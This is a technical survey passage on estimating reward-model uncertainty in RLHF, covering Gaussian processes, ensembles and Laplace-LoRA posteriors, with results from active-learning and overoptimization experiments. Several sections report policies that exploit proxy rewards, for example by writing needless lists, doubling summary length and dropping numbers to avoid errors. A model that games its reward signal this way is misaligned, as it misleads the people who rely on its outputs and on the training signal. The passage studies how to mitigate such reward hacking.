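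In the argument experiments, the Gaussian process with only averaged word vectors as input had an accuracy of 71 per cent and a log loss of 1.12 on the clean data. Predicting 50 per cent for every pair would have given a better log loss, 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with logarithms to base 2. Ten of the arguments this model wrongly rated as more convincing were full of exclamation marks and capital letters. With only the linguistic features, the model underrated sound arguments with spelling mistakes and overrated well-written arguments that didn't take a clear side.

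Adding features doesn't necessarily help, because distances between items grow with the number of features. With the Gaussian kernel at κ = 1, two items that differ by 1 on every feature have a covariance of 0.61 with one feature, 0.007 with ten and about 10⁻²² with a hundred. With a covariance that small, comparisons provide almost no information about new items. To prevent this with 32,310 features, Simpson and Gurevych multiplied the usual length-scales by about 3,600, a factor they chose from four candidates by accuracy on the training data. Two arguments that differ by the median amount on every feature then have a correlation of about 0.996. The length-scale determines how quickly uncertainty rises away from the training data, so the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar text depended largely on a choice among only four factors.

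Modern text embeddings, the vectors that neural networks produce to represent a text's meaning, are better than word averages but have the related problem that they can rate opposite opinions as more similar than matching ones. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studied whether people agree with statements close to their own in the embedding space. One participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 to a version that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", but only 0.82 to a statement that expressed the same opinion in different words.

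Suppose a Gaussian process with κ = 1 models this participant's preferences on these embeddings, scaled to length 1, and is given a reward of 1 for the original statement. It estimates a reward of 0.88 for the opposite opinion, with a variance of 0.23, and 0.84 for the same opinion, with a variance of 0.30. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty would increase the wrong statement's lead from 0.04 to 0.11. No single value of κ can reverse the order, because a Gaussian kernel always assigns a higher correlation to closer items.

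Blair and colleagues built 875 such cases by having GPT-4o rewrite participants' statements. The four embedding models they tested put the preferred statement closer in 58 to 65 per cent of cases on ordinary data, but in only 6 to 48 per cent of the constructed cases. Such cases are rare in ordinary text, but optimizing against the reward model can make them common. Responses that resemble good ones in the feature space but differ in what matters would then receive high rewards with little uncertainty.

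One remedy is to train the features on preferences. After Blair and colleagues retrained the embedding model on constructed cases, the similarities in the example were 0.79 for the opposite opinion and 0.81 for the same one. A projection fitted to votes on the topic separated them much further, to −0.74 and 0.99. A deep kernel goes further and trains a neural network together with the Gaussian process on top of it. But the posterior then covers only the function on top of the features and treats the features as certain. If the network places an answer about Maltese tenancy law next to well-rated answers about English law, the variance will be small even if the model has learned little about Malta.

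Bıyık and colleagues faced the same limit, noting that someone still has to design the features and that a Gaussian process is unlikely to work on raw trajectories. They could describe each golf shot using only its speed and angle, but nobody has a comparably short description of what makes a text answer good.

### Gaussian processes on language-model embeddings

Little work from 2025 and 2026 learns preferences with an exact, inducing-point or deep-kernel Gaussian process on response embeddings, and the performance of such models at the scale of current reward models remains largely unmeasured. The closest recent use of Chu and Ghahramani's likelihood is *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which helps a user find a preferred language model through pairwise comparisons of responses. Its kernel measures similarity between the capabilities of language models, so the items are models rather than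 texts, and there are far fewer of them.

Other researchers keep the language model's features and apply Bayesian methods only to the layer that turns them into a reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) puts a layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model and uses the uncertainty from a Laplace approximation to choose which comparisons to ask people about. The covariance matrix for this approximation takes up about 2 megabytes.

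## Ensembles of reward models in three experiments

A Gaussian process gets its uncertainty from a kernel that someone has to choose, while an ensemble gets it from disagreement between several reward models trained for the same task. A developer changes something between the training runs, such as the random seed, and measures how far apart the models' scores are. The scores should be similar where the comparisons determine how good a response is. Elsewhere, the models extrapolate differently and their scores spread out. *RewardUQ* calls ensembles the predominant way to estimate reward uncertainty in RLHF.

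The method depends on the runs extrapolating differently. Three experiments, published in 2022 and 2023, tested how much their extrapolations differ, and each result was more complicated than the one before.

### Disagreement in place of a posterior

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes the exact posterior over rewards as intractable for nearly all reward models at the scale of language models. An ensemble replaces the posterior with K equally weighted reward functions. The average of their scores is the best estimate of the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. The BALD rule still works if the average over the posterior is replaced with an average over the ensemble members.

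Suppose five members all give the first café name a 52 per cent chance of being preferred. For the two answers on Maltese tenancy law, they give the first answer 95, 90, 50, 15 and 10 per cent. The average is 52 per cent in both cases, but the expected information is zero for the café names and 0.43 bits for the legal answers.

Five members give only a rough measure of spread. Hahami and colleagues note that the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)) when the rewards are normally distributed, or 71 per cent for five members. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take 201 members.

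### What differs between members, and what it costs

The easiest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to change the fine-tuning seed, which sets the starting weights of the reward layer and the order of the comparisons. Bootstrapping adds variation by training each member on its own random sample of the comparisons. With either method, all the members start from the same pretrained language model. Changing the pretraining seed gives each member a different starting model, but the developer must then pretrain every member from scratch.

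Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources an ensemble needs. They keep the pretrained weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. An ensemble needs even fewer resources if its members are small separate networks, called heads, that all take the same features from one language model as input. The table shows the approximate resources needed for five members built on a model with 7 billion parameters.

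| What differs | Trained per member | Weights to store | Passes through the large model per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Everything, from scratch | 35 billion | 5 |
| Fine-tuning seed or data | 7 billion weights | 35 billion | 5 |
| Low-rank adapter | Usually under 1% of the weights | Just over 7 billion | 5 |
| Small head | A few million weights or fewer | Just over 7 billion | 1 |

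Adapter ensembles save memory, but each member still needs its own forward pass because adapters change the computation in the middle of the network. This extra computation limited the adapter ensembles in *RewardUQ* to models with 4 billion parameters, while its ensembles of heads could use much larger models. Averaging the members' weights into a single model would require only one pass but would lose the disagreement between them.

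For a linear head on fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so with a little regularization towards zero, every seed ends at the same weights and the heads stop disagreeing. The usual remedy is to regularize each head towards its own random starting weights instead. Each head then keeps its starting weights in directions that the comparisons don't cover, so the heads still disagree there, much as a posterior keeps its prior variance. A further term centres the rewards, so that a constant added to one member's scores doesn't count as disagreement.

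### Gleave and Irving: choosing which summaries to compare

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wanted to reduce the number of human comparisons that a reward model needs. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. They used existing human comparisons between summaries, with 92,858 training pairs for Reddit posts and a separate test set of 2,284 pairs for news articles.

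The ensemble members were small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model, with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers gave each member a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. For bootstrapping, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member.

The active-learning test used an ensemble of 417-million-parameter models to select 4,096 comparisons, each the most promising of 16 random candidates under one of three rules. The first rule chose the pair on which the members' predictions varied most. The second picked a member at random and chose by its highest reward, and the third, a simpler rule, chose the pair with a prediction nearest to 50 per cent. Over five random seeds, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

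To find out whether the uncertainty estimates or the selection rules were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to generate new labels. They then knew the true probability for every pair and could measure each prediction's error directly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variance in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated.

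A correlation of 0.36 is low, but even a perfect uncertainty estimate would have a correlation well below 1, because it gives only the typical size of an error. If the errors were normal and their true standard deviations typically varied by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction, those standard deviations would correlate with the sizes of the errors at only about 0.4. The result therefore shows that disagreement predicted individual errors poorly, but it doesn't show how much better an ideal posterior would have done.

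Gleave and Irving blamed the pretrained model that all the ensemble members shared. Fine-tuning needs little data because the weights stay close to their pretrained values, which also keeps the members close to each other. They suggested pretraining several language models, and speculated that thousands of members might be enough. More members would help only partly. With 42, the sampling error of the variance is already about 22 per cent, and more copies of the same pretrained model can't add variation that the first 42 lack.

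### Two designs that saved labels

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same comparisons. They kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed, trained an ensemble of small networks on its features and selected 320 pairs per round. Choosing pairs by BALD alone again did no better than random choice on the Reddit data. BALD scores each pair as if it were the only one to be labelled, so the batches contained many near-duplicates, and only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

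Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term that favours prompts from thinly covered regions of the feature space. It reached the same quality as random selection with 33 per cent fewer labels on the Reddit data and 68 per cent fewer on the news articles. It did worse without the disagreement term, and much worse when total uncertainty, which includes people's differences of opinion, replaced that term. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM needed 31 to 33 per cent fewer labels on the Reddit data, while BALD alone still gave no benefit there.

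Redundancy explains BALD's failure in these large batches better than it explains the failure in 2022. Gleave and Irving applied their rule to only 16 random candidates at a time, which probably made near-duplicates less likely. Melo and colleagues also measured only how well the reward model predicted held-out choices, not whether a policy trained on it improved.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger saving in an experiment that created its own comparisons. Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an algorithm chose two of them to compare. The reward model was an ensemble of ten heads that took Gemini Nano's fixed features as input. Each head had two layers of 128 units. Another reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro, stood in for the human rater. Its choices were noisy enough that two labels for the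 same pair agreed, on average, only 62 per cent of the time.

The best algorithm, double Thompson sampling, draws a random head and picks the response that head scores highest. It then draws heads again until one scores a different response highest, and the rater compares the two. Each response in a comparison is therefore the best one according to at least one head, except when repeated draws fail to find a second such response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. It also did better than the best algorithm without uncertainty estimates. An algorithm that chose the pair with the most disagreement did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor.

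Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the ensemble's uncertainty, using the joint probability of several labels. If half the heads give a response a 90 per cent chance of winning and half give it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, but the ensemble gives an 82 per cent probability that two independent labels for that pair will agree. That probability would be 50 per cent if every head gave 50 per cent. The ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as a single reward model did, but it predicted labels jointly much better.

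These results limit the 2022 finding more than they contradict it. The goal was to find the best of 100 responses, not to predict preferences between random pairs, and the algorithm could compare any two of the 100. Also, the rater was a neural network, whose preferences may be easier for another neural network to learn than people's.

### Coste and colleagues: ensembles against overoptimization

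Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models and an ensemble of five reward models instead of one. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The five reward models in an ensemble trained for five passes on the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in the random seed. The labels always followed the gold reward in one version of the data, while in the other the researchers reversed 25 per cent of them to imitate disagreement among annotators.

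They combined the members' scores in three ways:

- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose five ensemble members give one response scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, and all give another response a 3. The first response has the higher mean (4 against 3), but the second has the higher minimum (3 against 0). The second also wins after subtracting λ times the variance from the mean with λ = 0.5, because the first response's variance of 4 lowers its score to 2. The minimum and the variance penalty are both pessimistic, but they make different assumptions about how wrong the members could be.

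In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, gold reward never fell as n increased when the ensemble scored responses by its members' minimum reward or used a variance penalty. When the ensemble used the mean reward, gold reward did fall if the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached a final gold reward up to about 30 per cent higher than that of the average single model without label noise, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noise.

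Percentages of a reward are hard to interpret because a reward scale has no natural zero. Coste and colleagues also report how often the ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single model's. For the 44-million-parameter models with noisy labels, ensembles using the mean won 57.8 per cent of these comparisons, those using the minimum won 58.3 per cent, and those using the variance penalty won 58.2 per cent. The next table gives the figures for the other two model sizes, also with noisy labels.

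| Size of each member | Best-of-n: mean | Best-of-n: variance penalty | PPO: mean | PPO: variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain came from averaging five models, and the penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added more, about 7 to 8 points. The PPO figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model the ensemble is compared with.

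Under PPO, both forms of pessimism, taking the ensemble's minimum reward and penalizing variance, reduced overoptimization, but each also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimized their mean reward, but only about 20 per cent with a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed, which supports the idea behind penalizing variance. Ensembles of four or five members performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

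Part of the benefit may come from reducing overfitting. Developers usually make fewer than five passes over the comparisons, and an overfitted model makes more errors that the other members don't share, which averaging removes. The 25 per cent of labels that were reversed were also chosen at random, but human annotators make systematic mistakes too, such as favouring a longer answer because it looks thorough. Every member learns those mistakes, so averaging doesn't remove them.

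A smaller experiment suggests that ensembles may not need full copies of the reward model for this use. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared an ensemble of three separate reward models with an ensemble of three linear heads on one shared network. Each main network had 1.3 billion parameters. Under PPO, the two ensembles reached similar gold rewards, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model.

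### Eisenstein and colleagues: a different pretraining run for every member

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's explanation directly. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They built ensembles of five reward models, either from different pretraining runs or all from the same run.

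The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The first two used human comparisons, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another. A larger T5 reward model and Google's PaLM 2 language model evaluated the results.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of the same 64 summaries, two models from the same pretraining run agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and two from different runs in 26 per cent.

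The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 on the reward model used to select it, 2.63 on other models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 on models from other runs. Checking a selection with a model from the same run therefore reveals less than half of the overrating that a model from another run would reveal. The gap between the selecting model's score and the score from other runs was 0.28 points at 220 million parameters, 0.56 at 770 million and 0.53 at 3 billion, so larger models didn't close it within this range.

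The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat an ordinary response from the same policy, according to the larger T5 model. Each selected response is the best of 64 responses for summarization and the best of 32 for the assistant task.

| Reward model | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Assistant, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
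| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, and using different pretraining runs helped further. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smallest models and hurt with the largest, so here too the gain came mainly from averaging. According to Hahami and colleagues, the minimum, which is the most pessimistic rule, can do worse than the mean in small or correlated ensembles because it discards every score except the lowest.

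Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n sampling. On the summaries, with 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from the larger T5 judge from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, but only from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of members from different pretraining runs. The ensemble thus prevented almost two-thirds of the decline. The T5 judge's scores for pretraining ensembles declined only at the smallest reward model size. This judge had trained on these comparisons. PaLM 2, which had not, showed more declines, so a judge can apparently have some of the same errors as the ensemble it evaluates.

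### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' style that earned high scores from every member. They found five:

- Assistant policies wrote lists in about half of their answers, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. About 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons had this format, and it was as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones.
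- Policies trained on the Reddit comparisons wrote summaries twice as long as before.
- Those summaries also copied passages twice as long from the original post.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries.
- Those summaries left out many of the numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

Pretraining the members with different random seeds wasn't enough to prevent these errors. The experiment found that ensembles only reduce overoptimization, whereas Coste and colleagues had nearly eliminated it. The labels are one likely reason for the difference. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and all the members extrapolated this weak tendency to lengths far beyond those in the data. Randomly reversing labels, as Coste and colleagues did, introduces no such tendency.

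The algebra of a shared error is short. Write member i's score as the true reward plus a shared error b plus an individual error eᵢ. Subtracting the average score from each member's score cancels both the true reward and b, so the spread depends only on the individual errors. If the true reward is 3 and the members give 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the error is 2. Averaging K members with independent individual errors of variance s² leaves an expected squared error of

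b² + s²/K.

With b = s = 1, this is 2 for one member, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the optimal policy for the biased average reward.

### Adapters that training pushes apart

If ensemble members are too alike, training can be designed to make them differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, began with ordinary adapter ensembles and found their uncertainty estimates unsatisfactory. Adapters normally start with one of their two thin matrices set to zero, so at first none of them changes the pretrained network.

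To remedy this, they stack the other thin matrix, A, from all the members into one tall matrix. Its rank equals that of a single adapter if the members' matrices are identical, and the sum of their ranks if they point in independent directions. Rank is hard to optimize, so training increases a smooth substitute, the sum of the stack's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two adapters of rank 1 and equal length, this ratio is 1 if they are parallel and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

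The reward models were a 350-million-parameter OPT model for summaries and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for an assistant. Zhai and colleagues report that the diverse ensembles quantified uncertainty effectively, and that penalizing that uncertainty was key to reducing overoptimization. For the assistant, however, the gold reward model had 3 billion parameters, less than half the proxy's size, and was chosen because it had been trained on more data.

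Disagreement among the members is an imperfect measure of uncertainty for two reasons. First, the preference loss applies only to the members' average reward, so one member could add an arbitrary function to its rewards and another could subtract the same function, creating disagreement without changing the loss. Second, members with perpendicular weights can still make the same mistakes. All the adapters learn from the same labels and start from the same pretrained model, so each could learn to reward length through different weights.

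### Whether a Bayesian posterior would detect a shared error

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the missed errors to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data, although they estimate it well near the boundary between better and worse responses. They suggest methods that account for distance from the data, and cite Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process as an example. Whether such a method would help depends on the kernel, the features and the source of the error.

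A Bayesian linear layer on the same features as the ensemble can overestimate reward far from the training data. For example, one feature might measure length, with a posterior for the reward per unit that has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. In the training data, two responses to the same prompt rarely differ by more than one unit. If the policy writes a response 10 units longer, the layer predicts a gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. If the benefit of length levels off and the true gain is 1, the prediction is wrong by nine standard deviations. The uncertainty grows with the difference in length, but the predicted gain grows just as fast, so a penalty of one standard deviation still leaves a gain of 9. An ensemble of linear heads with slopes between 0.9 and 1.1 would fail in the same way.

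With a Gaussian kernel on the same feature and κ = 1, the estimate ten units from the data would instead return to the prior mean, and the variance to its prior value. The extra length would then add no estimated reward, and an uncertainty penalty would lower the response's score. The same would happen to a long response whose length was justified.

A linear posterior has an advantage over a fine-tuned ensemble on features that hardly varied in training. It keeps the full prior variance in those directions, while the ensemble's members may all have nearly the same weights from pretraining. An ensemble recovers much of this advantage if each head stays close to its own random starting weights.

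The lists are harder to detect than the long summaries. The reward models for the assistant trained on about 22,000 comparisons, or 44,000 answers, of which 8 per cent, or roughly 3,500, contained lists. A single answer with a list is therefore close to the training data, and a posterior based on distance could reasonably give it a small variance. The policy changed how often it wrote lists, including for prompts where a list didn't help, and a method that scores one response at a time can't measure that frequency.

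A posterior also cannot correct an error that comes from the annotators. If people consistently choose the longer of two equally good answers, length predicts their choices, and each further comparison makes the posterior more certain that longer answers are better.

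## Bayesian posteriors over a language model's reward weights

The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani applied to rewards, can estimate uncertainty from the weights of one trained reward model, whereas an ensemble needs several models. A language model has too many weights to include them all, so developers usually apply the approximation to the last layer or a set of low-rank adapters and treat the rest of the network as certain. In the most direct test, penalizing the uncertainty from such a posterior reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Two other Bayesian reward models, both from 2026, outperformed ordinary ones on several tests, but their gains seem to come from regularization and network design rather than from estimates of which rewards are uncertain.

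### A linear head with a normal prior

In the simplest case, a language model with fixed weights turns a prompt and response into a vector of features z, and a linear head computes the reward θᵀz. *RewardUQ* gives the weights θ a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The Laplace posterior is then a normal distribution, centred on the trained weights, with covariance matrix H⁻¹, where

H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

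The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of the choice. Each comparison adds precision only along the difference between its two responses' features, z⁺ − z⁻. It adds most when p is near 0.5, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3. For responses with features z and z′, the variance of the first reward is zᵀH⁻¹z, and the variance of the gap between the two rewards is (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′).

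This model is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Under the prior, the rewards of any set of responses are linear combinations of the same normal weights, so they are jointly normal, and the covariance between the rewards of z and z′ is zᵀz′/λ. A Laplace approximation gives the same predictions whether one applies it to the weights or to the rewards, because the rewards are linear in the weights. The model therefore differs from Chu and Ghahramani's only in its kernel and its logistic noise.

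*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p) in practice, following earlier work on active learning. Each update to the model changes its predictions, so the exact H would have to be recomputed over all the comparisons, while the simplified H only needs a new term for each new comparison. The simplification overstates the information in a near-tie by a factor of 4 and in a comparison with a gap of 3 by a factor of 22. Rescaling the variances can correct a constant factor, but not one that varies between comparisons. The simplified variance also doesn't depend on the labels, so a thousand unanimous judgments produce the same H as a thousand contradictory ones.

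### Why a high variance doesn't always mean an unfamiliar response

Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. The training data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit on feature 1 and agree on feature 2, and the model predicts a near-tie for each. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the precision of the first weight, so H is diagonal with entries 26 and 1.

| Features of the response | Prior variance | Posterior variance | Share of prior variance left |
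|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| (10, 0) | 100 | 3.8 | 4% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 52% |

The reward for the response (10, 0) has almost four times the variance of the reward for (0, 1), although the comparisons tested feature 1 a hundred times and never tested feature 2. This is correct as a measure of uncertainty about the reward, because any small error in the first weight is multiplied by ten. But if the variance is used to detect unfamiliar inputs, it ranks the two responses in the wrong order. A response with features near zero has almost no variance, however strange it is. If the language model maps a string of random tokens to such features, a threshold on the variance won't flag it.

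The share of the prior variance that remains is more useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. The variance itself is the right quantity for a penalty during optimization, because it describes the likely error in the score. Neither measure can detect a strange response with the same features as a familiar one.

As in Chu and Ghahramani's model, the variance of a single reward also includes uncertainty about the level shared by all responses to a prompt. For example, if feature 2 indicates whether the prompt is in a particular language, its weight keeps its full prior variance even if half the training prompts are in that language, so rewards look equally uncertain in familiar and unfamiliar languages.

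Averaging these rewards over the posterior gives the same rewards as an ordinary regularized model, because the average of θᵀz is the reward at the posterior's centre. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that weights each response by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. Replacing each advantage with its posterior mean leaves the policy update unchanged. The posterior's spread matters only if the developer uses it separately, for example to compute the probability that an advantage has the wrong sign. For an advantage of 1, that probability is 2 per cent if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 31 per cent if it is 2.

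### From the last layer to the adapters

A common compromise is to apply Bayesian inference only to the last layer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a good balance between computation and approximation quality. However, this approach can't distinguish between two responses that have the same final features.

Yang and colleagues go deeper into the network with Laplace-LoRA, a method they took from earlier work on fine-tuned language models, where it had improved calibration. They first train a reward model in the usual way, using low-rank adapters. They then compute the curvature of the loss with respect to the adapter weights, add the prior precision λ and invert the result to get a covariance matrix Σ. For a new response, the reward under slightly different weights is approximately

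r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂),

where θ̂ stands for the trained weights and g is the gradient of the reward with respect to them. The reward is then normal, with mean r(θ̂) and variance

Λ = gᵀΣg.

Yang and colleagues note that the linear approximation usually predicts better than drawing weights from the posterior and running the network with each draw. The Laplace approximation already treats the network as linear near its trained weights, so the original network may predict poorly at weights drawn from the posterior.

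The formula for Λ is the linear head's formula with the gradient in place of the features, so this is also a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Gradients contain more information than final features. If two responses reach the same final features by different routes through the network, a change to an inner adapter can give them different rewards, so the posterior can be uncertain about the difference between their rewards. As in the two-feature example, a response whose reward barely changes with the adapter weights has a small variance, however unusual the response is. Scoring a response takes longer than with a linear head because computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network.

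The curvature matrix has to be compressed. An adapter matrix with 4,096 inputs and rank 8 has 32,768 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about a billion entries. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adapter methods, describes the usual remedy, approximating the curvature by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the adapter matrix's inputs and one for its outputs. These have 4,096 × 4,096 and 8 × 8 entries, or about 17 million in total.

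### Laplace-LoRA against overoptimization

Yang and colleagues follow the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It came from AlpacaFarm, a public simulation of human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 70 million. For the test, the policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts.

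The researchers compared two ways of lowering a reward for uncertainty, with a range of values for the coefficient k:

- standard-deviation penalty: r − k√Λ
- variance penalty: r − kΛ

Suppose one response has reward 4 and variance 0.25, and another has reward 5 and variance 4. With k = 0.5, the standard-deviation penalty gives scores of 3.75 and 4, so the more uncertain response ranks higher. The variance penalty gives 3.88 and 3, so it ranks lower. The variance penalty is smaller than the standard-deviation penalty when the standard deviation is below 1 and larger when it is above 1. Its size relative to the reward also depends on the reward's units, because doubling all the rewards quadruples the variances.

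Yang and colleagues estimated the gold reward at each n by averaging over every possible set of n responses out of the 12,500. If N responses are sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the i-th response has the highest score in a random set of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging this way makes full use of the samples, but at n = 12,500 there is only one possible set, so the last point on each curve depends on a single response per prompt.

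With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward of the selected responses began to fall at large n. Both penalties improved results considerably and performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller n. An ensemble of proxies trained with different seeds also clearly beat the single proxy, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved results further.

In the combined method, Yang and colleagues treated the members' rewards as independent, so the variance of their average is (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ)/n² for n members. If five members each have a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.2. This formula omits disagreement between the members. If they score a response at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, the formula still gives 0.2, whereas treating the five posteriors as equally likely alternatives would give 5, the sum of each member's variance of 1 and the variance of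 4 between their scores. Independence is also doubtful because the members share their labels and pretrained model. The combined method therefore probably underestimates uncertainty, although it performed best.

The gain here must come from the penalty, because Laplace-LoRA leaves the trained reward model unchanged. It is less clear whether the penalty works by detecting unfamiliar responses. Yang and colleagues found that it grew with n and took this as a sign that the uncertainty estimates work as intended. In a linear model, however, rewards and their standard deviations grow together, so the highest-scoring responses would tend to have large variances whether or not they are bad. A good control would be to replace Σ with the identity matrix, which would penalize long gradients without using any information from the comparisons. The candidates also came from the policy that wrote the training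 responses, so the experiment tests rare outputs of a familiar policy rather than outputs of the new policy that reinforcement learning produces.

The proxy was a hundredth the size of the gold model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies suffer less from overoptimization, so a larger proxy would have had less room for improvement. The labels contained none of the systematic mistakes that human annotators make. The paper concludes that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but it reports results only for best-of-n sampling.

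### Choosing comparisons with a last-layer posterior

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), Cercola, Capretti and Formentin choose comparisons using a posterior over the reward head's weights alone. The Hessian for these weights is small enough to compute exactly. They point out that the Hessian for a whole network would be too large to store and might have negative curvature in some directions, in which case it couldn't define a normal distribution.

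The algorithm first picks the response that scores highest under a random draw from the posterior, as in double Thompson sampling. It then picks a second response by combining two standardized scores. One favours strong responses, and the other favours responses whose probability of beating the first is most uncertain. A coefficient α balances the two, with α = 1 using only strength and α = 0 using only uncertainty.

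They first compared the method with a Gaussian process on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization test with a narrow, curved valley. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural network with a Bayesian last layer used its full budget of 4,000.

In the language-model experiment, the policy and the reward model both came from a network with 70 million parameters, and PairRM, an existing preference model, stood in for the annotator. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons.

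| Choice of comparisons | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 | 59.3% | 63.5% |

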